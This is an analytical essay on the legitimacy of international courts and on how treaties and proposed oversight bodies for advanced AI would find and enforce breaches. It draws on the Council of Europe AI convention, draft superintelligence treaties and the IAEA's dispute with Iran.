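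The most serious objection is that elections and hearings do not let citizens reverse a decision. If a national court makes an unpopular ruling, voters can often elect a parliament that changes the law. Voters in Denmark cannot change the Convention without the agreement of 45 other countries, and there is no European electorate for them to persuade. Von Bogdandy and Venzke's reforms would make courts more open and more representative, but the public would still lack this basic democratic power. The objection is weaker for human rights courts than for trade courts, because the task of human rights courts is to protect people whom a majority might mistreat.

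### A feared court and an ignored one

In one hypothetical case, a powerful country threatens to blockade any state that does not join a court and obey it, so every state does. The court's judges favour the powerful country and give no reasons. In another, states join a court freely. Its judges are impartial, hear everyone concerned and explain their rulings, but every government ignores the rulings.

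| Account | The feared court | The ignored court |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Illegitimate, because threats produced the agreement | Legitimate, because governments freely promised to obey |
| Raz | Illegitimate, unless its rulings lead states to act better for reasons other than fear | Legitimate wherever a state would act better by obeying, even if no other state did |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Illegitimate, because it lacks free support and openness | Doubtful, because it is fair and open but provides little benefit |
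| Von Bogdandy and Venzke | Illegitimate, because it has great power and no democratic justification | Well justified in its procedures, but with little power to justify |

No account treats obedience as proof of legitimacy. A court that governments obey out of fear, without accepting that its rulings bind them, does not even have de facto authority.

It is harder to say whether a court that governments ignore has legitimate authority. On Raz's account, the answer depends on the kind of case. A government ordered to stop beating prisoners would act better by obeying, whatever others do. But when a court draws a border, a country gains little by respecting it while its neighbour sends troops across. Raz thought that political authorities normally need real power to be legitimate, because much of their value lies in coordinating what people do.

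Buchanan and Keohane's standard becomes circular when governments ignore a court. The court provides little benefit because governments do not support it, and they can then cite the lack of benefit as a reason not to support it. The consent argument avoids this problem because a government that promised to obey cannot use the damage done by its own disobedience as an excuse.

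## What AI treaties and treaty proposals would delegate

Arguments about legitimacy matter most when a body has the power to decide, but states have given international bodies very little power over AI. States have signed one general treaty on AI, which has not taken effect, and created UN bodies that can only advise. Researchers have proposed much stronger agreements, including one that would let two governments order a third to give up its AI chips.

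### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, but can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles directly to companies. The EU will use its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

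The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development, unless testing an AI system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trains a powerful model would therefore often fall outside the convention until it tests or releases the model.

No court or committee can rule on a breach of the convention. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about it must negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice, which can include the Conference of the Parties, where all the parties meet. The conference can recommend how to interpret the convention, according to the proposed EU decision reproduced by EU Monitor, but cannot impose its view. Each party reports to the conference on what it has done and sets up its own oversight at home. A party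 can leave with about three months' notice.

The Council of Europe says the convention will take effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three of the Council's member states. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026. By late October only the EU had ratified the convention, so it cannot take effect before February 2027.

The EU's ratification does not count towards the three required from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Its 27 countries are members, but under the proposed decision only the EU should become a party. The three ratifications would then have to come from countries outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, which have all signed. The United States has signed but not ratified, and China has not signed.

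The EU's AI Act delegates far more, though only for models on the EU market. In Alter's terms, this delegation is other-binding. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The European Commission supervises the developers of such models. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU court.

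### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts publish a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. At the dialogue, governments, companies and others discuss AI governance. Neither can make binding decisions or hear complaints against states. The General Assembly could not easily have given them these powers, because its own resolutions on such matters are only recommendations.

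The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Beijing-based organisation, proposes building on both bodies. With the panel's support, a new mechanism would classify risks and issue early warnings. These warnings would lead only to discussions, among technical experts for manageable risks and among government ministers or leaders for the most serious ones.

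### Three proposals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

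Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed about a dozen earlier proposals and recommended the main terms of a "conditional" treaty, under which governments would pause work on a model only if testers found its risks unacceptable. The World Internet Conference's report lists what a UN-centred system should be able to do but does not draft treaty articles.

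| Question | Council of Europe convention | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds a breach? | Nobody with binding power | An executive council, at first the United States and China | AI safety institutes decide whether a model is too risky | Reviewers assess compliance, and arbitrators settle disputes |
| By what vote? | None | Consensus | Not specified | Not specified |
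| On what evidence? | Parties' own reports | Declarations, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections | Tests of the model and audits of its developer | Regular evaluations and shared information about risks |
| With what consequence? | Recommendations | More monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions or force | Governments pause development | Public assessments and binding settlements |
| With what appeal? | None | None | Not specified | Not specified |
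| How does a state leave? | About three months' notice | 12 months' notice, and it must give up or disable its AI hardware | Not specified | Not specified |

### A council of two

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers had used for some leading models by August 2025. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector present at the data centre. If either inspector refused a Brazilian company, Brazil's government could complain only to the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

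The council would set policy and appoint the head of a technical body that runs the system from day to day. Article XI describes what happens when one party suspects another of a breach:

1. The first party notifies the second, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council.
2. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
3. If this does not resolve the matter, the first party can ask the council to adjudicate. The council can have the technical body gather documents and hold closed sessions, and can approve a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice.
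4. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the country's AI activities or make it give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions".

The council decides by consensus, and Article XI does not bar a member from voting on its own case. The council could therefore find against Brazil or France, but it could find against the United States or China only if the accused government agreed. Those two would rely on monitoring each other, and each would run its own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learns.

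Under Article XII, any party with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence may also act alone, taking necessary and proportionate action to stop it. This can include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes, though normally only as a last resort. The draft presumes that unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so evidence of an oversized training run could be enough to justify an attack. The council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus, so an American strike would count as unjustified only if the United States agreed.

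Scher and colleagues base Article XII on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 applies when "an armed attack occurs", and a training run is hard to describe as one. Parties could promise not to retaliate against one another for actions taken under Article XII, but under the third-party rule their treaty could not take away the rights of a state that never joined.

### What the draft takes from chemical weapons law

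Scher and colleagues modelled Article XI on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. That treaty also lets one party demand an explanation from another, with a deadline of ten days instead of five, and has an executive council that helps resolve doubts. But its council has 41 members and needs a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions. The conference of all parties decides on penalties. In 2021 it suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, after investigators had concluded that the Syrian air force used chemical weapons.

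The two texts also have opposite rules for challenge inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The draft requires consensus to start one, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. This change resembles going back from the WTO's rule on setting up dispute panels to the older rule, under which a defendant could block a panel.

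The Chemical Weapons Convention lets parties take a dispute to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) if both agree. Its council or conference can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion, with the General Assembly's authorisation. Scher and colleagues mention ICJ referral in their commentary but do not include it in Article XI of their proposed treaty, so nobody outside that treaty's council could review a finding that a country must surrender its chips.

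The commentary suggests a possible role for one other court, the International Criminal Court. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues write that parties might explore extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers' deliberate attempts to build superintelligence. They refer to the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, which neither the United States nor China has joined.

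### Changing the rules and leaving

The power to amend the agreement may matter more than the power to find a breach. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect once the Executive Council agrees on it. Other parties can make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. A country that joined would accept in advance any new duties the United States and China later agreed to impose. By contrast, amending the European Convention on Human Rights requires every member's agreement.

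A country may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have put its "supreme interests" at risk, a phrase that also appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It must give 12 months' notice, the same as at the International Criminal Court. During that year it must put its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under the council's control or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions.

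Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures but leave them out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or new chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Either measure could let the remaining parties enforce the agreement without the departing government's cooperation.

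### Safety institutes as judges

Scholefield and colleagues would leave the main decision to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as the United Kingdom and Japan. The institutes would set a computing threshold and test any model above it during development. If they found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure the developer paused. The institutes would judge models rather than states, but a government that let development continue would break the treaty.

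The institutes would form an international network, but each might only be able to examine models developed in its own country, because the most thorough tests require security clearance. The other institutes would then have to accept its results. An American institute would in effect decide whether American companies could continue, and the proposal does not explain what would happen if a Chinese institute disagreed. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote. They suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, though governments would still be responsible for enforcement.

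The available evidence is also weak. The British institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, explains that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon.

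Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will need to prove danger, and wants tests that would convince the public, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to prove safety, as companies do in other high-risk industries. They concede that developers cannot yet fully explain how their systems reach conclusions. With present methods, a strict burden on developers could stop nearly every model above the threshold, while placing it on governments could let a dangerous model through. If a treaty gave institutes the decision without assigning the burden of proof, the institutes would have to assign it themselves.

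### Who sets the threshold

The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would create quite different bodies:

- Miotti and Wasil proposed a treaty banning dangerous AI, with an international organisation to monitor and enforce it.
- Tolga Bilge proposed a joint laboratory to develop models above 10²³ operations, and a complete ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵.
- Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that certifies countries, not companies. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so a country that failed would lose access to markets.
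- Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a framework convention, a broad treaty whose members add detailed agreements later.

The lowest threshold for oversight among these proposals is 10²¹ operations, and the highest, from the campaign group PauseAI, is 10²⁵, ten thousand times as high. Whoever sets the threshold largely decides which companies the treaty affects. The threshold also has to change often, because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing. Scholefield and colleagues cite two researchers who recommend a review every couple of months, far more often than states can amend a treaty.

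Miotti and Wasil would let all parties revise the threshold at a meeting in Geneva at least once a year. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes revise it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The fastest arrangements give officials the most power, and ordinary member states would have a direct say only under Miotti and Wasil's proposal.

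### Arbitration for governments and companies

The World Internet Conference proposal comes closer to creating a tribunal. It calls for mediation and arbitration procedures with "binding channels" for disputes among governments, companies, research institutions and the public. It cites the WTO as an example of enforceable dispute settlement, although losing governments can now often block WTO rulings by appealing to its Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

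The WTO is also an odd model for the system the report describes, because only governments can bring cases there. A system that let companies or members of the public bring cases would be more like investment arbitration or the European Court of Human Rights. It would probably receive many more cases than the WTO, and governments would find it harder to keep sensitive disputes out of it.

The report would base a new global platform on a mandate from the General Assembly. The mandate might give the platform broad political support, but it could not oblige any state to arbitrate. The report says binding duties would have to come gradually, through instruments such as international conventions. States would then have the usual choice between accepting compulsory jurisdiction and consenting to each case.

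### AI agents that follow treaties

All these proposals depend on someone checking conduct and responding to a breach. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes trying to prevent breaches instead. States would use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and build them to obey instructions unless an action would violate a chosen treaty. If a treaty banned cyberattacks on power grids and an official ordered an agent to disable a rival's grid, the agent would refuse.

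The paper covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private companies. It presents the idea as a way to make promises more credible. Governments may be reluctant to let foreign inspectors watch everything their agents do, since this could reveal military or commercial secrets. If they could show that the agents were unable to break the treaty, monitoring might not need to be as intrusive.

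An agent would have to interpret the treaty before following it. One option in the paper is for agents to apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires reading a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of its purpose. Lawyers who apply these rules often disagree, and agents could too. If each state trained its own agents, it would have some influence over how they read its obligations. This would raise the same problem as France's declaration in the Norwegian loans case, which let the French government decide for itself which disputes were domestic.

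The other option is to write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and create an arbitral or judicial body to apply them. Such a body could settle a disagreement between two states' agents, but its ruling would change nothing until both states' agents followed it. States could agree in advance to build agents that accept the body's rulings automatically. To avoid complying, a government that lost would then have to replace or alter its agents, whereas Congress only had to do nothing after the *Avena* judgment. Other states would still need a way to detect the change and to check that the government was not using different agents elsewhere.

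*Treaty-Following AI* argues that international law should treat an AI agent's acts as those of the state that deployed it. It rejects making agents legal persons as unnecessary and possibly harmful. Under its approach, if an agent misread the treaty and broke it, an injured state could bring a claim against the deploying state, if a court had jurisdiction.

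## What an AI oversight body could take from courts

An AI oversight body is an international institution with power to make findings about how states or companies develop advanced AI. None has yet ruled on a dispute between states, so anyone designing one has to learn from other institutions. Courts are one model, but inspection agencies may be a closer one, because inspectors look for evidence on site, while courts mostly rely on what the parties bring.

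### The finding against Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept the IAEA's inspections, known as safeguards, and each signs its own agreement with the agency. *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974) covers all nuclear material in Iran's peaceful activities.

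The IAEA's statute sets out what happens when inspectors find a breach:

1. The inspectors tell the director general, who informs the Board of Governors.
2. The Board decides by majority vote whether the state has failed to comply, and calls on it to put things right.
3. The Board reports the breach to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
4. If the state still does not act, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of equipment. The members can suspend a persistent offender's rights by a two-thirds vote.

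The Board consists of 35 governments rather than judges, and none has a veto. The states most advanced in nuclear technology have seats by right, and the full membership elects the others.

For years the Agency investigated uranium traces at places that Iran had not declared. It concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three of them, which had been part of an organised programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025 the Board adopted a resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It found that Iran had broken its agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully with the investigation. The Board also found that the Agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

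Nineteen governments voted in favour, three (China, Russia and Burkina Faso) voted against, and eleven abstained, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The Board put off its report to the Security Council to give Iran time to cooperate.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in (Reuters, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). UN Geneva (2025) mentioned rumours of an imminent Israeli strike in its report on the vote, so the timing does not show that the finding caused the attack. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency under a new law, complaining that the Agency had not condemned the bombing (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026).

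In November 2025 the Board urged Iran to apply safeguards in full. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). In June 2026 the Board noted that Iran had not remedied the breach (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The four governments that introduced the resolution acknowledged that the Board had repeatedly deferred a report that the statute required (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

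The Council discussed Iran on 27 October, but China and Russia can veto any sanctions, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that the referral was widely seen as symbolic. As of 19 November, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran had still not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium.

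The same procedure had more effect twenty years earlier. The Board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council the following February, MyJoyOnline notes. The Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The statute was the same in 2026, but China and Russia were no longer willing to act against Iran.

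Iran argues that American and Israeli attacks made safe access "materially impossible", and that the attackers then used the disruption as a pretext (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026)). This is a reasonable complaint about access since June 2025, especially as the United States bombed the sites and then co-sponsored the resolution. But the original finding concerned Iran's conduct before the bombing, so the complaint does not rebut it.

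An independent tribunal could have separated these two questions. Iran's safeguards agreement lets either side take a dispute to three arbitrators, unless it concerns a Board finding that the Agency cannot rule out diversion to weapons. The wording of this exclusion suggests that Iran could have asked arbitrators whether it had failed to cooperate, but no tribunal has confirmed this inference. DIPublico's *Iran's (Non-)Compliance with its Non-Proliferation Obligations Revisited*, a legal commentary on the 2005 finding, argued that only the International Court of Justice (ICJ) or an arbitral tribunal could settle with authority whether Iran was in breach.

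### An invented dispute over a data centre

Suppose a treaty bans AI training runs above a certain amount of computing but exempts national defence, and states A and B have both joined. A tells the treaty's oversight body that B is carrying out a forbidden run in a data centre, and offers satellite images of new cooling equipment and the account of an engineer who has left B. B denies the run, says the centre's work is a military secret, and argues that the body has no jurisdiction over defence. Nobody has decided such a case, so the conclusions about A and B are inferences from what courts and nuclear inspectors have done.

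### Does B's consent cover the data centre?

B accepted the treaty with its defence exemption, and courts respect such limits. The ICJ applied Canada's fishing reservation even though Canada had made it to protect a policy of doubtful legality. The South China Sea tribunal likewise declined to rule on a military standoff. If the treaty exempts whatever a government calls defence, B can probably avoid oversight by putting the building under military command.

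Nuclear safeguards offer a better rule. Iran may use nuclear material for some military purposes, such as powering a submarine, but it must tell the Agency, promise not to make weapons with the material, and agree with the Agency on how long to suspend safeguards. The Agency learns nothing classified about the activity. An AI treaty could require B to declare a defence data centre before using it, so that B could not claim the exemption for the first time after A complained.

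The comparison with courts is strong here because judges would read B's consent in much the same way whatever the treaty's subject. The nuclear comparison is less exact. Inspectors can measure how much uranium a navy has taken, but a declared military data centre could be used for permitted work one week and a forbidden training run the next.

### Who decides whether the body has jurisdiction?

The body should decide whether it has jurisdiction, and the treaty should say so expressly. Otherwise a party could end any case by denying jurisdiction. Courts have long experience with this problem, and there is no reason to think AI changes the legal answer.

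The practical difficulty is that a ruling on jurisdiction could come too late. The Indus Waters arbitrators ruled on their jurisdiction almost seven years after Pakistan filed its case, mostly because the World Bank had paused the process, while B's training run might last a few months. The ICJ partly solves this problem by issuing emergency orders once it finds that it appears to have jurisdiction, and settling the question fully later. An AI body could use the same two-stage test, with a deadline of days for the first stage.

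### What evidence can the body demand?

International courts are a poor model for obtaining documents. The ICJ can ask a government for them, but it can do little more than note a refusal. In the *Corfu Channel* case, which Britain brought after mines damaged its warships off Albania, Britain refused to produce its naval orders on grounds of secrecy. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal. They let Britain rely on indirect evidence that Albania had known about the mines, since Albania controlled its coast and Britain could not investigate there. This evidence had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

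A could use that rule, because B controls the data centre. But satellite images show only that a building uses a lot of power, and a centre that runs existing models for customers uses a lot too. The engineer may also be mistaken or hold a grudge, so somebody has to go inside to check.

Iran's safeguards agreement shows how inspectors can check compliance without publishing what they see. The inspectors must protect industrial secrets and may share what they learn only with the Board and with staff who need it. Iran can also ask them to study sensitive design information at its own site. AI inspectors could similarly read the computing records inside the data centre and report only whether the run had exceeded the limit.

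The Board's second finding in June 2025 is the most useful precedent. The Board had to prove only that Iran had left the Agency unable to verify that no uranium had been diverted, not that Iran had diverted any. If B locked the door, the AI body could make a similar finding within days. Since B might have a real secret to protect, the finding would be fair only if the body said clearly that it had found a refusal and not a forbidden run.

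The timing of inspections matters more for AI than for uranium. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that governments can track computing hardware more easily because it is physical, while anyone who has a model can copy it without limit. Inspectors who arrive late might still find the chips, but the finished model could already have been copied elsewhere.

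### Who can block the people who decide?

One government stopped the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body from working by blocking appointments to it, and B or an ally would have the same incentive to block appointments to an AI oversight body. Iran's safeguards agreement keeps either side from blocking the appointment of arbitrators. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If a seat is still empty after thirty days, either side can ask the president of the ICJ to fill it. Any two of the three arbitrators can then make a decision without the other.

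This part of the court experience applies almost unchanged to an AI body, because filling a seat is the same task whatever the dispute is about. Inspectors need similar protection. Iran may object to any inspector the Agency proposes, and the Board can only consider what to do if repeated refusals impede inspections. In 2023 Iran used this right to reject several of the Agency's most experienced inspectors. An AI treaty could require each state to approve a long list of inspectors when it joins, and forbid it to remove names once it faces a complaint.

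### Who will act on the finding?

Suppose the body finds against B and tells it to stop. Investment awards, which national judges treat as debts, are one example of reliable enforcement from courts. They do not help much here, because A wants B to stop doing something and no foreign judge can switch off a data centre. Referring B to the Security Council would fail if a permanent member protected B, as happened with Iran.

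The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a device worth copying. The deal suspended the UN's earlier sanctions, but any of the major powers in it could start a thirty-day countdown, after which the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A veto could block that vote, but it could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany started the countdown in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. China and Russia could not veto this, but they deny that it was valid, so the device did not secure their cooperation.

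An AI treaty could require members to stop selling advanced chips to any state that violates it, unless two-thirds of the members vote to excuse the violation. This would be a serious threat to a country that imports its chips, but not to one that makes its own.

### What happens if B leaves?

Leaving the International Criminal Court does not end a case that the court was already considering. The AI treaty should have the same rule, so that B could not cancel A's complaint by withdrawing.

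Inspections are more vulnerable than court cases because inspectors need B to let them in, while judges can finish a case from the file. Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as Iran remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which a state can leave on three months' notice. After the Board reported Iran in September 2026, lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). They were debating the idea in November, according to the headline of Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

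The treaty could require B to keep admitting inspectors until any pending case ended, even if B was no longer a member. A government determined to finish its training run would probably refuse. The rule would still have some value, because refusing would itself breach the treaty and give other members a legal reason to keep their chip ban in place.

### The case for an independent adjudicator

The nuclear model leaves the finding to governments. One can argue that an AI treaty should give it to independent people instead:

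1. States will sometimes disagree about whether one of them has broken the treaty, because the evidence is technical and partly secret.
2. If the accuser or the accused decides, the other has little reason to accept the result.
3. If other governments decide, they may vote for their allies.
4. Other states are more likely to believe independent adjudicators who hear both sides and give reasons.
5. States are more willing to limit their own AI development if they trust the process that catches cheats and clears the innocent.
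6. An AI treaty should therefore have an independent adjudicator.

The Iran votes give some support to the worry that governments will protect their allies, since China and Russia opposed both the finding of June 2025 and the referral of September 2026. But alliances don't fully explain the votes, because the Board based its finding on years of technical reports, and the votes in favor rose from 19 to 23. A board of governments with good inspectors can reach a sound decision.

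It is less certain that independence makes a ruling more believable. Myanmar's government pointed to the divided vote when it dismissed the ICJ's genocide judgment. An adjudicator is unlikely to persuade the losing government. Its real audience is the states that have not taken sides and must decide whether to keep trading with B.

The strongest argument for an adjudicator is that it could clear the innocent, which gives B a reason to want one too. One draft AI treaty would let a party attack a suspected data centre based on its own reading of the evidence. If A's engineer was lying, a quick and trusted ruling might be B's best protection against an attack.

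### The case against

Opponents can reply with an argument of their own:

1. A training run may take only months, and its owner can quickly copy the finished model.
2. Adjudication takes years.
3. Much of the evidence is secret, so adjudicators cannot fully explain their rulings.
4. The few states with most of the computing power can stay out or ignore a ruling.
5. An adjudicator would therefore act too late, convince few people, and restrain mainly the states that matter least.

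Full judgments are too slow for an AI oversight body to rely on. The Gambia's case against Myanmar took seven years. Interim orders can be much faster. Iran's safeguards agreement lets the IAEA Board demand urgent action while a dispute about the agreement is pending. In 1999 Germany asked the ICJ to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, and the judges issued an order the next day. Arizona executed him anyway, so interim orders can reduce delay but don't solve the problem of defiance.

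A mistaken interim order would also harm B, because "every month matters" in AI development, as Ball writes. A rival could make a false complaint just to slow B down. National courts often require a claimant seeking an urgent order to promise to pay for the harm it causes if the claim fails. A treaty could require the same of A.

**Secret evidence.** A standing panel of technical experts could examine secret material and give the adjudicators its conclusions. The Indus Waters Treaty already divides work between an engineer and a tribunal, though India and Pakistan have disagreed over which should go first. Outsiders would still have to trust the panel, but they might have to take less on trust if its reports were published. The IAEA's Board published the director general's reports on Iran along with its resolution in June 2025.

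Concentrated power is the hardest objection to answer. A treaty can reserve benefits such as access to chips for its members, which may attract states that need to import chips, but the leading states already have those benefits. A rule that stops members from blocking appointments protects the body from sabotage, but it may also lead these states, which the body most needs, to refuse to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this difficulty by requiring safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that copied this would exempt the United States and China, the two countries that Ball names as leading in AI.

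These objections rule out a slow court that tries to run the whole system. They are much weaker against a small tribunal that reviews inspectors' findings by a set deadline, provided that the leading states accept it. Without those states, the tribunal could still settle disputes among the other members, but it could not do its main job.

### Should the effort go elsewhere?

Ball draws a different conclusion from the same problem. He accepts that very capable AI may one day need a global system, but sees no present path to one:

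1. The United States and China are rivals, and international institutions are weakening.
2. Countries have a right to decide how to use AI, and it is unclear how anyone could police global limits without watching every use of it.
3. The United States can build a working system at home now, and other countries could adopt it later.
4. Private organisations work across borders more easily than governments do.
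5. American effort should therefore go mainly into private governance at home, though diplomacy may continue.

Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. AI developers could choose to join one, and it would audit them every year. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm users cause by misusing their models. If a private body were negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and all the developers it had certified would lose that protection. This is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body.

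The claim about politics has good support, since the United States has disabled one international tribunal and sanctioned another. But rivals can still reach agreements, as Washington and Moscow did when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. The worry about surveillance applies more to limits on how people use AI than to a ban on very large training runs. Inspectors enforcing such a ban would need to watch large data centres, not every user, although Ball notes that developers can increasingly spread training across many locations.

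Private governance would do little for A. B's military doesn't face lawsuits, so it has no reason to seek a certificate. A also would not trust an auditor that B's government had licensed. Ball designed his system for American companies, and it may serve them well even if it does not settle disputes between states.

National and international oversight can also support each other. Under its safeguards agreement, Iran must keep its own accounts of nuclear material, and the Agency checks them with independent measurements. National auditors could record how developers use their largest data centres, and international inspectors could test a sample of the records. If countries built those auditing systems now, inspectors under a later AI treaty would already have records to check.
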